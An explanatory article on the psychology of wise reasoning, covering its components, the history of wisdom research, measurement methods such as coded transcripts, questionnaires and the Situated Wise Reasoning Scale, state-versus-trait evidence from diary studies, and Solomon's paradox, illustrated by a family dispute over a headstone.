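# Wise reasoning and its effects on interpersonal and political conflict

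## What wise reasoning is

Wise reasoning is a way of thinking about difficult social problems. Someone who reasons wisely about a conflict recognises the limits of their own knowledge, expects the situation to change, tries to see it as the others involved do and as an outsider would, and looks for a compromise. The idea comes from the psychology of wisdom but is narrower than the everyday sense of wisdom, because it covers only how a person thinks about a problem, not how they then behave. Psychologists have studied it mostly in conflicts, from family arguments about money to hostility between ethnic and political groups.

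One family argument used in the research came from the American advice column *Dear Abby*. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) reprints the letter. Its author, Igor Grossmann, is a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada who has led much of the research. The parents of the letter-writer's husband, Ralph, and his siblings, Curt and Dawn, died six years ago and still have no headstone. Dawn has raised the matter every year, wants an expensive stone and has saved $2,000 for it. Now she has chosen a design, written the epitaph, ordered the stone and told her brothers to pay her back their share. The letter-writer thinks they owe nothing, but expects endless complaints if they refuse. Interviewers asked participants what would happen next, why, and what the family should do.

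Two imaginary replies, on the pattern of the transcripts that Grossmann prints, bring out the difference. The first would score low:

> Dawn ordered the stone, so Dawn pays (*applies one rule and doesn't look for a compromise*). If her brothers had cared, they would have bought one years ago (*states a guess about motives as fact, which shows no intellectual humility, and doesn't try to see their side*). They won't give her a cent, and she'll never forgive them (*predicts a single outcome and assumes it will never change*).

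The second would score high:

> I don't know what the stone cost or what the brothers can afford (*intellectual humility*). Dawn has felt guilty about that grave for six years, while Ralph and Curt may feel she made a family decision without them (*others' perspectives*). They might pay and resent it, or refuse and find that she gets over it. The situation could also look different in a year (*change and several possible outcomes*). A neighbour hearing the story would probably notice that nobody ever agreed on a price (*an outsider's viewpoint*). Perhaps the brothers could contribute what a plainer stone would have cost (*search for compromise*).

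Scorers look for signs of certain habits of thought in a person's reasoning and don't grade the conclusion. The first speaker may well be right that the brothers owe nothing, and a person can show all of these habits and still give poor advice.

### The components

- **Intellectual humility** is recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong.
- **Recognition of change and of several possible outcomes** is expecting people and relationships to change, and seeing that a conflict can unfold in more than one way.
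- **Attention to others' perspectives**, or perspective-taking, is trying to understand how another person sees the situation.
- **An outsider's viewpoint** is looking at the conflict as an uninvolved person would. The outsider has no stake in the matter, whereas the other party does.
- **Search for compromise** is looking for a settlement that takes in the interests of the people in conflict.

These five make up the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), a 21-item questionnaire about one recalled conflict. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* gives sample items. The one for compromise is about considering whether a compromise was possible, so a person can score on it even if they concluded that none was. The one for others' perspectives is about telling the other person what the two might have in common, which goes beyond understanding a point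 of view and is already a step towards making peace.

The list of components has varied between studies. *Getting Wisdom*, a doctoral dissertation (Grossmann, 2012), used six. It separated the expectation of change from the number of outcomes a speaker foresees, and compromise from a wider concern with resolving the conflict, but it did not include an outsider's viewpoint. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) used four. Two studies of "wise reasoning" may therefore have measured slightly different things, although humility, change, other viewpoints and compromise appear in nearly every version.

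### Problems without a correct answer

Psychologists call a problem well-structured if it supplies everything needed to solve it and anyone can check the result, as with a school algebra problem. The headstone quarrel is ill-structured because the letter leaves out facts that matter, the siblings want different things, and there is no correct answer to check a solution against.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that mental development ends in adolescence, when people master formal procedures such as propositional logic. Grossmann traces the components of wise reasoning largely to the "neo-Piagetians", who replied that such logic is not enough for the ill-structured problems of adult life. One of them, Michael Basseches, listed 24 patterns of mature thought in 1984, including recognising the limits of one's knowledge, noticing change, and fitting different perspectives together.

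*Imagining and building wise machines*, an article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues on what AI designers might learn from human wisdom, explains in more detail what makes such problems hard. Sometimes the difficulty lies in the goals, because two values may have no common scale or the choice may change what the person choosing wants. Sometimes nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, because they cannot list them all, small differences at the start have large effects, the situation keeps changing, or it lies far outside anyone's experience. Sometimes a best answer exists, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computation.

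The headstone quarrel has several of these features, and each makes one component of wise reasoning useful. Dollars and a sister's goodwill can't be measured on a common scale, so there is no total to maximise, and a settlement that everyone can live with becomes a sensible goal. The known facts are incomplete, which is a reason to say so and ask questions. The brothers' first response will change how Dawn feels, so a forecast that assumes today's tempers will last will probably be wrong. Part of the problem is what each sibling thinks the others meant, so a person who considers only one side lacks some of the relevant information.

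This argument explains why the components ought to help, and it would hold even if nobody had tested them. But it is limited, because many quarrels contain a well-structured part (did Dawn ask before she ordered?) that a wise reasoner has to notice. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* therefore goes too far when it describes interpersonal conflicts as problems that simple right-or-wrong judgments cannot resolve. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a mother, Willa, who advises her quarrelling children to compromise over money and put their relationship first. They add that she would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Whether the stress on compromise makes the well-structured part of a quarrel harder to notice is disputed.

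### From wisdom to wise reasoning

Psychologists came late to the study of wisdom. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, found fewer than ten journal articles per decade with "wisdom" as a keyword before the 1980s, and 28 in the 1980s. In 1976, Vivian Clayton and a colleague published a study of what the word means to ordinary people. The adjectives that Americans associated with wisdom fell along three dimensions: cognition (being experienced and observant), reflection (introspection, intuition) and social feeling (empathy, understanding). The study described how people think of wisdom, but it gave no method for telling whether a particular person was thinking wisely about a particular problem.

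Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin defined wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct and understand life. They asked people to think aloud about short problems, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Raters then scored the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of strategies for handling it, awareness of life's varied contexts and how they change, recognition that people's values differ, and acknowledgement of uncertainty and ways to manage it. Researchers who study wise reasoning kept the last three criteria almost unchanged but dropped the requirement for expert knowledge.

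Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory shifted attention to the purpose of the thinking. For Sternberg, wise people use their knowledge and skills for a common good. They do this by balancing their own interests, other people's and the wider community's, over both the short and the long term, guided by ethical values. Ralph would have to weigh his bank account against Dawn's grief and the peace of the family, this month and ten years from now. A clever, well-informed bargain that left Dawn worse off would not meet Sternberg's definition.

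Grossmann and colleagues returned to transcripts but had a different complaint about the Berlin problems. One line about a girl who wants to marry gives almost no social context to reason about. So they wrote full newspaper stories about group conflicts in places unfamiliar to their participants: immigration in Tajikistan, oil in the Pacific state of Chuuk, and a struggle between two ethnic groups in Djibouti. For a second study, they used real advice-column letters about siblings, friends and spouses. They recruited the 247 adults in the first study from households picked at random from a Michigan county's phone book, and most of them returned for the second. Coders who knew neither the hypothesis nor the speakers' ages rated every transcript on the six components, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). The published account, *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010),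 states its main finding in its title. In the dissertation's figures, the top fifth of reasoners averaged about 65 years of age and everyone else about 45.

To test whether the coders were rewarding wisdom or only their own idea of it, Grossmann showed each of 141 specialists four answers to one of the stories, two high-scoring and two low-scoring, and asked which were wiser. The specialists preferred the high-scoring answers on five of the six stories and had no clear preference on the letter about a married couple. The check is useful but lenient. The 2010 paper describes the specialists as professional counsellors and wisdom researchers, yet about half were university professors, and all belonged to a network set up to study wisdom. Their agreement shows that the scoring fits what scholars mean by wisdom, but not that the high scorers' families would quarrel less.

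By 2019 researchers had many overlapping but different definitions of wisdom, and a group calling itself the Wisdom Task Force met to look for common ground. This led to the common wisdom model of 2020. The Journal Entries podcast page *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann* quotes the model's short definition of wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing". The model has two parts, moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition. The moral aspirations are to balance one's own interests with other people's, to pursue truth, and to keep in mind the humanity one shares with others.

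Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Much of it has nothing to do with wisdom. A student who rereads a proof for slips, for example, is monitoring their reasoning against a clear standard. Perspectival metacognition means monitoring and steering one's thinking by coordinating several points of view when no such standard is available. According to Johnson and colleagues, people come to a quarrel with ready-made rules of thumb, such as "whoever orders it pays for it" and "family comes before money". When these rules give conflicting answers, as they do here, people need humility, perspective-taking and the rest to find out what information the rules require (such as what the stone cost), choose between them, and check that the result is not absurd. *Navigating the Unknown*, a recent review of the field by Grossmann and Weststrate, makes the same distinction. Proverbs, stories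 and role models offer candidate strategies, and perspectival metacognition regulates which of them a person uses and when.

The moral half of the model excludes people who reason skillfully for bad ends. A swindler can also study how the victim sees things, prepare for several outcomes and offer attractive compromises, but is not wise by the 2020 definition because the moral aspirations are missing. A transcript scored only for the components might not reveal this, and most experiments on conflict have scored only the components. Commentators asked how the two halves fit together, and *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) clarified what morality means for wisdom and how it relates to the metacognitive half.

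A second criticism shows why "wise reasoning" is a more modest term than "wisdom", and a more accurate one for what researchers usually measure. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) accepts the model as an account of wise *reasoning* but doubts that it covers wise *behaviour*. Glück has studied wisdom for more than twenty years and can give an answer that would probably score as wise, but she admits that in family conflicts she sometimes shouts and slams doors, or at least wants to. At such moments she fails to regulate her emotions, an ability the model leaves out. She suspects this is because the task force surveyed wisdom researchers and kept what most of them agreed on, and they agreed less about emotions. In an earlier survey, 30 experts had rated the importance of empathy to wisdom at 8.3 on a nine-point scale and that of emotional regulation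 at 8.0.

### Reading the numbers

Two statistics recur in this research. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that goes with variation in the other, so an r of .25 accounts for about 6%. A standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Interpreting either statistic requires knowing how many people were studied. In Grossmann's second study, 8 academics averaged 1.67 for wise reasoning and 37 other people with postgraduate education averaged 1.57, a d of almost 0.5. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance with only 8 academics, and in the first study the academics had scored slightly lower than the others.

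Correlations also help show whether wise reasoning is one thing or several. In the dissertation, the six components correlated at .25 on average, high enough for Grossmann to add them into one score. But recognising the limits of one's knowledge correlated at .43 with foreseeing several outcomes and at only .03 with expecting change. Smith and colleagues later studied 499 North American adults who reported on adverse experiences over a year. A network of separate features that influence one another fitted their answers better than a single underlying quality did. A total score is therefore a convenient summary, and two people with the same total may reason quite differently.

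### Intelligence, empathy, humility and indecision

If Curt were a brilliant lawyer, he might prove in ten minutes that no contract binds him to pay for the headstone, and anticipate every other objection, but overlook his sister's grief. His answer would score low on wise reasoning despite his intelligence. The data fit this distinction between intelligence and wise reasoning fairly well. In the dissertation, the coefficient linking wise reasoning to vocabulary was .25, and the coefficient for remembering strings of digits was .01. Grossmann also cites a 1998 study in which standard measures of intelligence and personality together accounted for 14% of the variation in wise thinking. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) found that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about such conflicts, in an online survey of 2,145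 people and a laboratory study of 299. The result held after controlling for cognitive ability. The separation is incomplete, though, because longer answers scored higher in the first conflict study (r = .33), which gives fluent talkers an advantage that may have little to do with wisdom.

Empathy is harder to separate from wise reasoning. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open problem whether empathy is an element of wisdom or a distinct construct. A cousin might feel Dawn's grief so keenly that he rings the brothers and shames them into paying. He has understood Dawn deeply but hasn't tried to understand anyone else. Glück, who wants emotion in the model, says a wise adviser empathises, but not so much that they lose sight of the larger picture. A mediator, on the other hand, might set out accurately what each sibling wants and feel nothing for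 any of them. That mediator could get the top score for wise reasoning, but Clayton's participants, who counted empathy and understanding as part of wisdom, might have hesitated to call the mediator wise.

Intellectual humility alone can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Ralph says that he may be wrong, that Dawn has thought about it more than he has, and that he will pay whatever she asks. He is humble, but he has failed to consider his wife, his brother or his budget. Johnson and colleagues give the more successful example of a leading cardiologist whose humility prompts her to consult a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Before she adopts his view, she also considers whether his expertise applies to this patient, a step Ralph leaves out.

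People who cannot decide are the hardest to classify. Asked about the headstone, they say that it depends, that there are many sides and many possible outcomes, but never what the family should do. On Grossmann's six components, this answer would score well for uncertainty and number of outcomes and badly for compromise and resolution, so its total would be middling, which is better than it deserves. Judging such answers is harder still because putting off a decision can be wise. A workable test is whether the delay has a purpose. Someone who says "let's see the invoice before we talk about shares" has named a missing fact and what it would change. But if they still say that it depends after seeing the invoice and hearing all three siblings, they are delaying payment of Dawn's bill without learning anything more.

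## How wise reasoning is measured, and whether it is a state or a trait

Psychologists measure wise reasoning in three main ways. Trained coders score what people say or write about a problem, people describe themselves in general terms on a questionnaire, or people recall one real conflict and rate how they thought during it. These methods often rank people differently. Glück and Weststrate (2022) report in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that scores from different wisdom measures tend to correlate at no more than .30, so one measure usually accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in another. Studies also differ on how wisdom changes with age. Some find that it rises, while others find that it falls, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or doesn't change.

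A wise reasoning score could reflect a state, which is how someone thinks on one occasion, or a trait, which is how that person tends to think across occasions. If Ralph reasons well about the headstone on Monday and badly on Tuesday, Monday's score is a poor guide to how he tends to reason.

### Coders who score what people say

As in the headstone study, every participant answers the same questions about the same problem, aloud or in writing. Two coders who don't know the hypothesis rate each transcript separately, and in an experiment they also don't know which instructions the participant received. *A Heart and A Mind*, a study of heart rate and wise reasoning, used a typical scheme in which coders rated humility, change, others' perspectives and compromise, each from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a great deal). Someone who says Dawn will never forgive her brothers would presumably get a 0 for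 change, while someone who explains how her anger might fade once the stone is up might get a 2.

Next, the researcher checks whether the coders agree. The usual statistic, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between transcripts rather than differences between coders. High agreement means the coders apply the manual in the same way, which they can do even if its criteria for wise reasoning are wrong.

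This method's strength is that coders judge the speaker's reasoning rather than the speaker's opinion of it. Calling oneself open-minded adds little to the score if the rest of the answer blames Dawn for everything. Everyone also responds to the same problem, so nobody scores higher because their quarrel was easier.

Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, which introduced the SWIS, describe several problems with having coders score wise reasoning from transcripts. Training coders and scoring transcripts takes so long that most studies have small or moderate samples. Researchers can't record a person's stream of thought during a real argument. They have also written separate coding manuals for personal reflections, advice about other people's dilemmas, group conflicts and election results, which makes it hard to compare scores across different kinds of problems.

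### General questionnaires

Respondents to a general questionnaire rate how well each statement describes them, and the researcher adds up the ratings. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory has 35 statements, including "I can learn a lot from others" and "My peace of mind is not easily upset". The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39, which cover cognitive, reflective and compassionate dimensions. Some count in reverse, so agreeing that "Ignorance is bliss" lowers the score.

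Such a questionnaire takes minutes, needs no coders and can give thousands of people the same items. It can also cover compassion and calm, which coders of wise reasoning usually leave out. But its statements don't refer to a particular situation, so Curt may sincerely report that he can learn a lot from others while thinking of his colleagues rather than his sister. Most people would also like the flattering statements to be true of them, which may bias their answers.

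This problem is worse for wisdom than for most traits, because humility is part of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Someone who has noticed how often they misjudge people may rate themselves lower than someone who has never noticed. Another reverse-scored item on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale is "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own". Agreeing with it lowers the scores of people who make excuses, but also of people who have had bad luck.

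Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, compared three general questionnaires with the Berlin think-aloud task and warned that a researcher's choice of measure may strongly influence the results. For example, scores on many wisdom questionnaires correlate with higher well-being, but *Looking Beyond Linear* reports no correlation between well-being and scores from an interview about participants' strengths and weaknesses as friends. The choice of measure also changes the size of Solomon's paradox, the finding that people reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own.

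Dong, Weststrate and Fournier pooled three decades of correlations and found that self-reported wisdom and wisdom rated from performance were both associated with openness to experience and well-being, though each also had some correlates of its own. A finding that holds for both kinds of measure is therefore more trustworthy, and Glück likewise has most faith in results that are consistent across measures.

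### Rating one remembered conflict

The SWIS was an attempt to combine the low cost of a questionnaire with the concreteness of a transcript. Respondents first reconstruct one recent conflict from their own lives. Then they rate how far they had each of 21 thoughts, or made each of 21 efforts, during it. The items fall into five facets:

| Facet | Number of items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4 | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" |
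| Change and several possible outcomes | 4 | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" |
| Compromise and resolution | 5 | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" |
| An outsider's viewpoint | 4 | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" |

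The order of the two steps matters. If someone asks Ralph whether he is open-minded, he can answer from his general picture of himself. But if he has just recalled what he and Dawn said on the phone, he is describing a specific evening, and it is harder to claim that he asked for her opinion when he remembers hanging up.

Brienza and colleagues tested the scale in eight studies with 4,463 people. They examined whether scores on it and on general wisdom questionnaires were related to four kinds of bias: self-deception (an honest but inflated view of oneself), impression management (deliberately presenting oneself well), the bias blind spot (believing others are more biased than oneself) and slanted explanations of who caused what. SWIS scores appeared to be independent of all four, unlike scores on the general questionnaires.

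The researchers also tested whether people with high SWIS scores balanced competing interests, which several theories treat as the purpose of wisdom. They looked at the balance between cooperating and protecting oneself (partly with economic games), between trying to change a situation and adjusting to it, and between blaming oneself and blaming the other party. People with higher SWIS scores were more balanced in all three respects. The general questionnaires did poorly on this test, since their scores were either unrelated to balance or associated with less of it.

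A later correction added a clarifying note and further factor analyses to the paper's supplement without changing the main text. Researchers use factor analysis to decide whether many items reflect one underlying quality or several, and for wise reasoning that question is still unresolved.

The SWIS is still a self-report, so it relies on respondents' unverified memories of what they were thinking. Those memories may also depend on how the conflict ended. Glück and Weststrate note that when people recall a time they acted wisely, they nearly always describe one that turned out well. SWIS respondents recall a conflict rather than a wise act, but someone who made up with their sister may still remember being more understanding than they were.

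Brienza and colleagues argue that people have less room for flattering generalities when they describe concrete events, and that the results on bias support this. Those results are good evidence against distortion from the wish to look good, but weaker evidence that the memories are accurate, since a person can misremember an argument without wanting to impress anyone. Some of the results about balance also come from the same respondents as the SWIS scores. A respondent who reports having considered the other person's side will probably also report that both sides were to blame, whatever happened. A recording of the quarrel or the other party's account would be a stronger check.

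Another drawback of the SWIS, which coded transcripts avoid, is that each respondent supplies their own conflict, so one person may be rating a disagreement about dishes and another a divorce. A difference between their scores may reflect the events as much as the people.

### Nine days of arguments

Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, used a daily diary to test whether people reason about as wisely in one quarrel as in the next. If they do, it matters little which quarrel they recall. Jarrett (2016) describes the procedure in *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*. The researchers recruited 152 men and women in Germany, whose average age was 27. Every day for nine days, participants received an email asking them to recall one bad experience from the day before and describe it in detail, including how they had responded. Most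 described arguments or disputes. They also reported whether they had shown intellectual humility, for instance by realising that they couldn't know how things would turn out, and whether they had seen the situation from different people's perspectives.

Over the nine days, some people reasoned more wisely on average than others, but these differences were smaller than how much the typical person varied from one situation to another. Participants reasoned more wisely when others were present than when they were alone.

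The researchers also found that how well people responded to an event was related more to how wisely they reasoned about that event than to how wisely they reasoned in general. When people reasoned more wisely than was usual for them, they took a broader view of the event, felt more positive and less negative emotion, suppressed fewer thoughts and forgave more. How wisely they reasoned on average over the nine days was related to only a few outcomes, such as how far they reinterpreted events in a better light.

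Some of the day-to-day variation must have been measurement error, because people answer a short daily questionnaire more carefully on some days than on others. But error alone would not explain why scores varied with who was present and how people felt about the event. A harder problem is that participants reported their reasoning and their feelings together, so a good mood while filling in the diary could have raised both. The diary also seems to have changed what it measured, since scores rose over the nine days, especially for self-transcendence, or looking beyond one's own point of view.

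Other evidence also suggests that wise reasoning varies within a person. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* cites experiments in which small changes of viewpoint, such as holding an imaginary conversation about a problem before answering, raised people's scores. Even people who score low on wisdom measures can recall situations in which they did something wise. Brienza and colleagues found that the same person's SWIS scores were only modestly consistent across different situations or times.

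### How many occasions a score needs

Grossmann and his co-authors concluded that researchers would need to test someone on at least nine occasions to get a good estimate of the person's general level of wise reasoning. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, shows why so many are needed.

Suppose that each score is the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the person, and an occasion part, which changes each time. Let *r* be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from the stable part. It is also the correlation we would expect between people's scores on one occasion and their scores on another. The occasion part makes up the remaining share, 1 − *r*. If we average a person's scores over *k* occasions, the stable part stays the same, but the ups and downs partly cancel out, and their variance shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average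 is the share of its variation that is stable:

reliability = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Take *r* = 0.3 as an illustration. Only 30% of the variation in single scores then comes from stable differences between people, which fits the diary's finding that people varied more from day to day than they differed from one another. For nine occasions:

reliability = (9 × 0.3) / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 2.7 / 3.4 ≈ 0.79

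Psychologists often regard a reliability of about 0.8 as good enough for research. With the same *r*, two occasions give a reliability of 0.46 and four give 0.63. Reaching 0.90, which is more suitable for decisions about individuals, would take 21 occasions.

Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker than they are. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability (assuming they measure the other variable perfectly). If people's general level of wise reasoning correlated at .40 with the quality of their marriages, researchers who measured reasoning once would expect to find a correlation of about .22, and those who averaged nine occasions would expect about .36. A weak correlation in a one-occasion study may therefore reflect either a weak relationship or the low reliability of a single measurement.

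The same reasoning partly explains why wisdom measures correlate so weakly. If *r* were 0.3 for each of two instruments, and each was used once on a different occasion, they would correlate at only .30 even if they measured exactly the same trait. But general questionnaires don't depend on a single event, so their scores should be steadier. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 should correlate at about .49 with a one-occasion measure of the same trait. Correlations of .30 or less therefore suggest that the instruments also measure partly different things.

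The formula treats occasions as interchangeable, but real quarrels aren't. Curt might reason well in every dispute at work and badly in every dispute with his sister. His average over nine occasions would be a reliable, middling score, but it wouldn't describe him accurately in either setting.

### One quality or several

The averaging so far has assumed that wise reasoning is a single quality. The year-long study of 499 adults by Smith and colleagues counts against that assumption, because a network model fitted the data better than a model with one underlying quality. *None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2021) appears to describe the same study. Every three months, participants recalled their most significant recent adverse event and reported how much they had used each of four features of wise reasoning.

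The alternatives to the network model were latent-factor models, in which the four features occur together because of a common hidden cause, a person's wisdom, much as a fever, a cough and aching muscles may all come from one infection. A network model doesn't require a hidden cause, because the features influence one another directly. For example, Ralph imagines how the past six years looked to Dawn. This makes him less sure that she was being unreasonable, which makes sharing the cost seem worth discussing.

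If a hidden quality produces all four features, practising one of them won't change that quality or the other three features. If the features influence one another, a change in one may spread to the rest. Better fit doesn't prove that they do, because networks and hidden causes can produce very similar patterns of correlation. Proof would take an experiment that changed one feature and tracked the others.

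Smith and colleagues also found that people's use of the four features varied across situations and was less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. Four events per person is a small sample for judging stability, and some of the instability probably comes from differences between the events people recalled.

They also found that patterns within people differed from patterns between people. Typing shows how this can happen. People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. If a study tested each typist only once, someone who wanted to make fewer errors could wrongly conclude from the results that they should type faster.

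Well-being may be such a case for wisdom. Progress-Focused's *How we reflect on our life experiences determines whether they make us wiser* (2023), a blog summary of a year-long study with the same number of participants, reports that wiser people had higher well-being, but that there was no such link within individuals over time. The diary study found nearly the reverse. People benefited on occasions when they reasoned wisely, but those who were wise on average saw few benefits. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, but they are compatible, because the diary measured how people felt about yesterday's argument and the longer study measured how their lives were going.

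This is a problem for much of the earlier research. In their systematic review, *Wisdom in time*, Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops, or what it leads to, rest on data collected at a single point in time. Such data can show that wiser people differ from others, but not that reasoning more wisely would improve a person's life. The review and the year-long study share most of their authors, so they aren't independent, but this limitation follows logically from collecting data only once.

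Suppose Ralph and Curt both fill in the SWIS about the headstone and get the same total. The total measures roughly how much of this kind of thinking each brother remembers doing in that one quarrel. They may still have reasoned differently, and their equal scores don't show that they will do equally well in the next family argument, or that either would be happier if he scored higher.

A single score is more useful for comparing groups. When an experiment randomly assigns people to two sets of instructions, good and bad days are spread about equally across both groups, so comparing their average scores shows whether the instructions changed how people reasoned on that occasion. Variation between occasions means that the experiment needs more participants, but it doesn't bias the result. There is much less support for using one test to rank individuals by wisdom or to choose a leader or mediator.

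### Staying wise under stress

People can differ in stable ways even if each person's wise reasoning varies from day to day. Grossmann and Weststrate describe a shift in the field from studying rare wise individuals to studying the processes behind sound judgment. But people may still differ in lasting ways that determine when those processes fail, and Glück and Weststrate built a model around this idea.

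Their model concerns wise behaviour in situations that are important, difficult, uncertain and emotionally challenging. Its cognitive components are knowledge about life, metacognitive capacities (which include most of what this research calls wise reasoning) and self-reflection. The non-cognitive components are an exploratory orientation (an open and curious attitude to experience), concern for others and emotion regulation. In the model, these determine how much of their cognitive ability people use when they act. Thoughtful people who can't stay calm therefore can't use that ability when it matters, while being calm and kind does little for people who have little insight to apply.

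Suppose two brothers, Ralph and Curt, both give excellent answers when an interviewer asks about a stranger's headstone, and coders give them the same score. Dawn then calls each of them and says that he never loved their mother. Ralph feels the insult, waits a moment and asks what has upset her. Curt shouts and hangs up. A diary would show that Curt's reasoning varies widely between calm days and bad ones. On Glück and Weststrate's account, this variation comes from something stable in Curt, his weak control over his anger.

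The model also explains why laboratory scores may be poor predictors of behaviour at home. Glück argues that an imaginary stranger's problem arouses little emotion, so people who differ greatly in self-control can do equally well on it. In one experiment on Solomon's paradox, people reasoned less wisely when they imagined their own partner being unfaithful than when they imagined someone else's partner being unfaithful. Glück finds it plausible that they would do even worse if it really happened. She knew of no research that had put people into real difficulties to measure their wisdom. Such an experiment would be hard to justify, so researchers mostly have to rely on people's accounts of difficulties they have already had.

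Emotion can also distort those accounts. Glück and Weststrate found that some people look back on bad experiences mainly to reach a comforting ending, while others explore what happened and what part they played in it. Exploration was associated with wisdom, and seeking comfort with well-being. Glück gives the example of a mother who could ask herself why she gets so angry with her teenage daughter, but would find it easier to blame puberty. If she blamed puberty, she could still sincerely report on the SWIS that she had double-checked her own opinion.

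Glück and Brienza's group both want measures that are closer to real life, and both accept that wise reasoning varies with the situation. They disagree about what to measure besides the reasoning. Glück and Weststrate's model predicts that as arguments become more heated, people who regulate their emotions well will lose less of their wise reasoning than people who don't. Brienza and colleagues found that SWIS scores correlate with adaptive emotion regulation, which fits the model, but this correlation doesn't show how the same person's reasoning changes as an argument gets worse. A longer diary study could test the prediction if it measured emotion regulation in advance and then followed each participant through many conflicts, some mild and some severe.

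## Why people reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than their own

If a friend rang Ralph about a sister who had ordered a headstone without asking, Ralph would probably wonder what the sister was thinking and whether the family could share the cost. When his own sister Dawn does the same thing, he may consider neither. This gap is an example of Solomon's paradox, named after the biblical king whom people travelled far to consult, but who managed his own life so badly that he helped ruin his kingdom. Grossmann and Kross coined the term and reported the first experiments on it in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014).

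One proposed explanation is that every component of wise reasoning requires people to look beyond their own viewpoint, and they already see a friend's problem from the outside. If this is correct, people who step back from their own problem should reason about it as wisely as they would about a friend's.

### The infidelity experiments

The first experiment involved 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships. A computer randomly assigned 51 of them to imagine that their partner had admitted having sex with one of their close friends. The other 53 imagined that this had happened to their best friend. After thinking about how the relationship would develop, the students rated how important it was to have more information and to look for a compromise, and how far they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed the ways things might turn out, and judges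 who didn't know which version a student had imagined counted the outcomes.

Grossmann and Kross combined the four answers into one score with an average of zero. Students who imagined a friend's partner cheating averaged 0.49, and those who imagined their own partner cheating averaged −0.51. The difference (d ≈ 1.1) is very large for this field.

The second experiment, with 120 students, added instructions about viewpoint. Students in the immersed groups asked themselves "Why am I feeling this way?" and used "I" and "me" as much as possible, even when imagining themselves in the friend's place. Students in the distanced groups used third-person pronouns and a name, either their own or the friend's. A student named Anna, for example, would ask why Anna felt that way.

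For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 469 American adults online, 267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80. They used the same four groups but replaced the infidelity story with one about betrayal, which they expected to mean more to older people. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that was associated with each comparison (partial eta squared).

| Experiment | Participants | Own problem vs a friend's | Own problem, immersed vs distanced |
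|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 students | 25% | not tested |
| 2 | 120 students | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 469 adults | 5% | 1.5% |

Both effects appeared every time the researchers tested them, but they were much smaller in the largest sample. The paper's subtitle says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap, which is too strong. In the third experiment, people who distanced themselves from their own problem still scored slightly below those who considered someone else's (p = .071). If the four groups were about equal in size, the published statistics imply that distancing closed roughly three-fifths of the gap. Grossmann and Kross pooled the second and third experiments and estimated the remaining gap at d = 0.15. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.98 to 1.28, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap or a large one.

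Older and younger adults scored almost identically, both when they reasoned about their own problems and when they reasoned about those of a friend or relative, so the gap between the two was similar at both ages. This is surprising because older people in the earlier Michigan study had reasoned more wisely than younger people about strangers' conflicts. Grossmann and Kross suggest that long experience teaches people how such conflicts usually go, but that people discount this knowledge once they know the particulars of a case, as they do with their own problems and those of friends or relatives.

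### How large the gap is

These experiments used imagined betrayals, but in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) asked about real conflicts. Participants described a close relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's. They then rated how useful 19 wise-reasoning strategies, such as trying to take the other person's perspective, would be for resolving that conflict, from 1 (very useless) to 5 (very useful).

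In the first of two studies, 267 Canadian students gave the strategies an average of 3.99 for a friend's conflict and 3.70 for their own (d ≈ 0.45). In the second, 356 American adults rated both kinds of conflict, and the averages were 3.85 and 3.79, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .099). Everyone rated their own conflict first, which may have shrunk the difference because they could have repeated their answers for the friend's.

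These ratings also measure something slightly different from reasoning, because Curt may know that listening to Dawn would be useful and still not listen.

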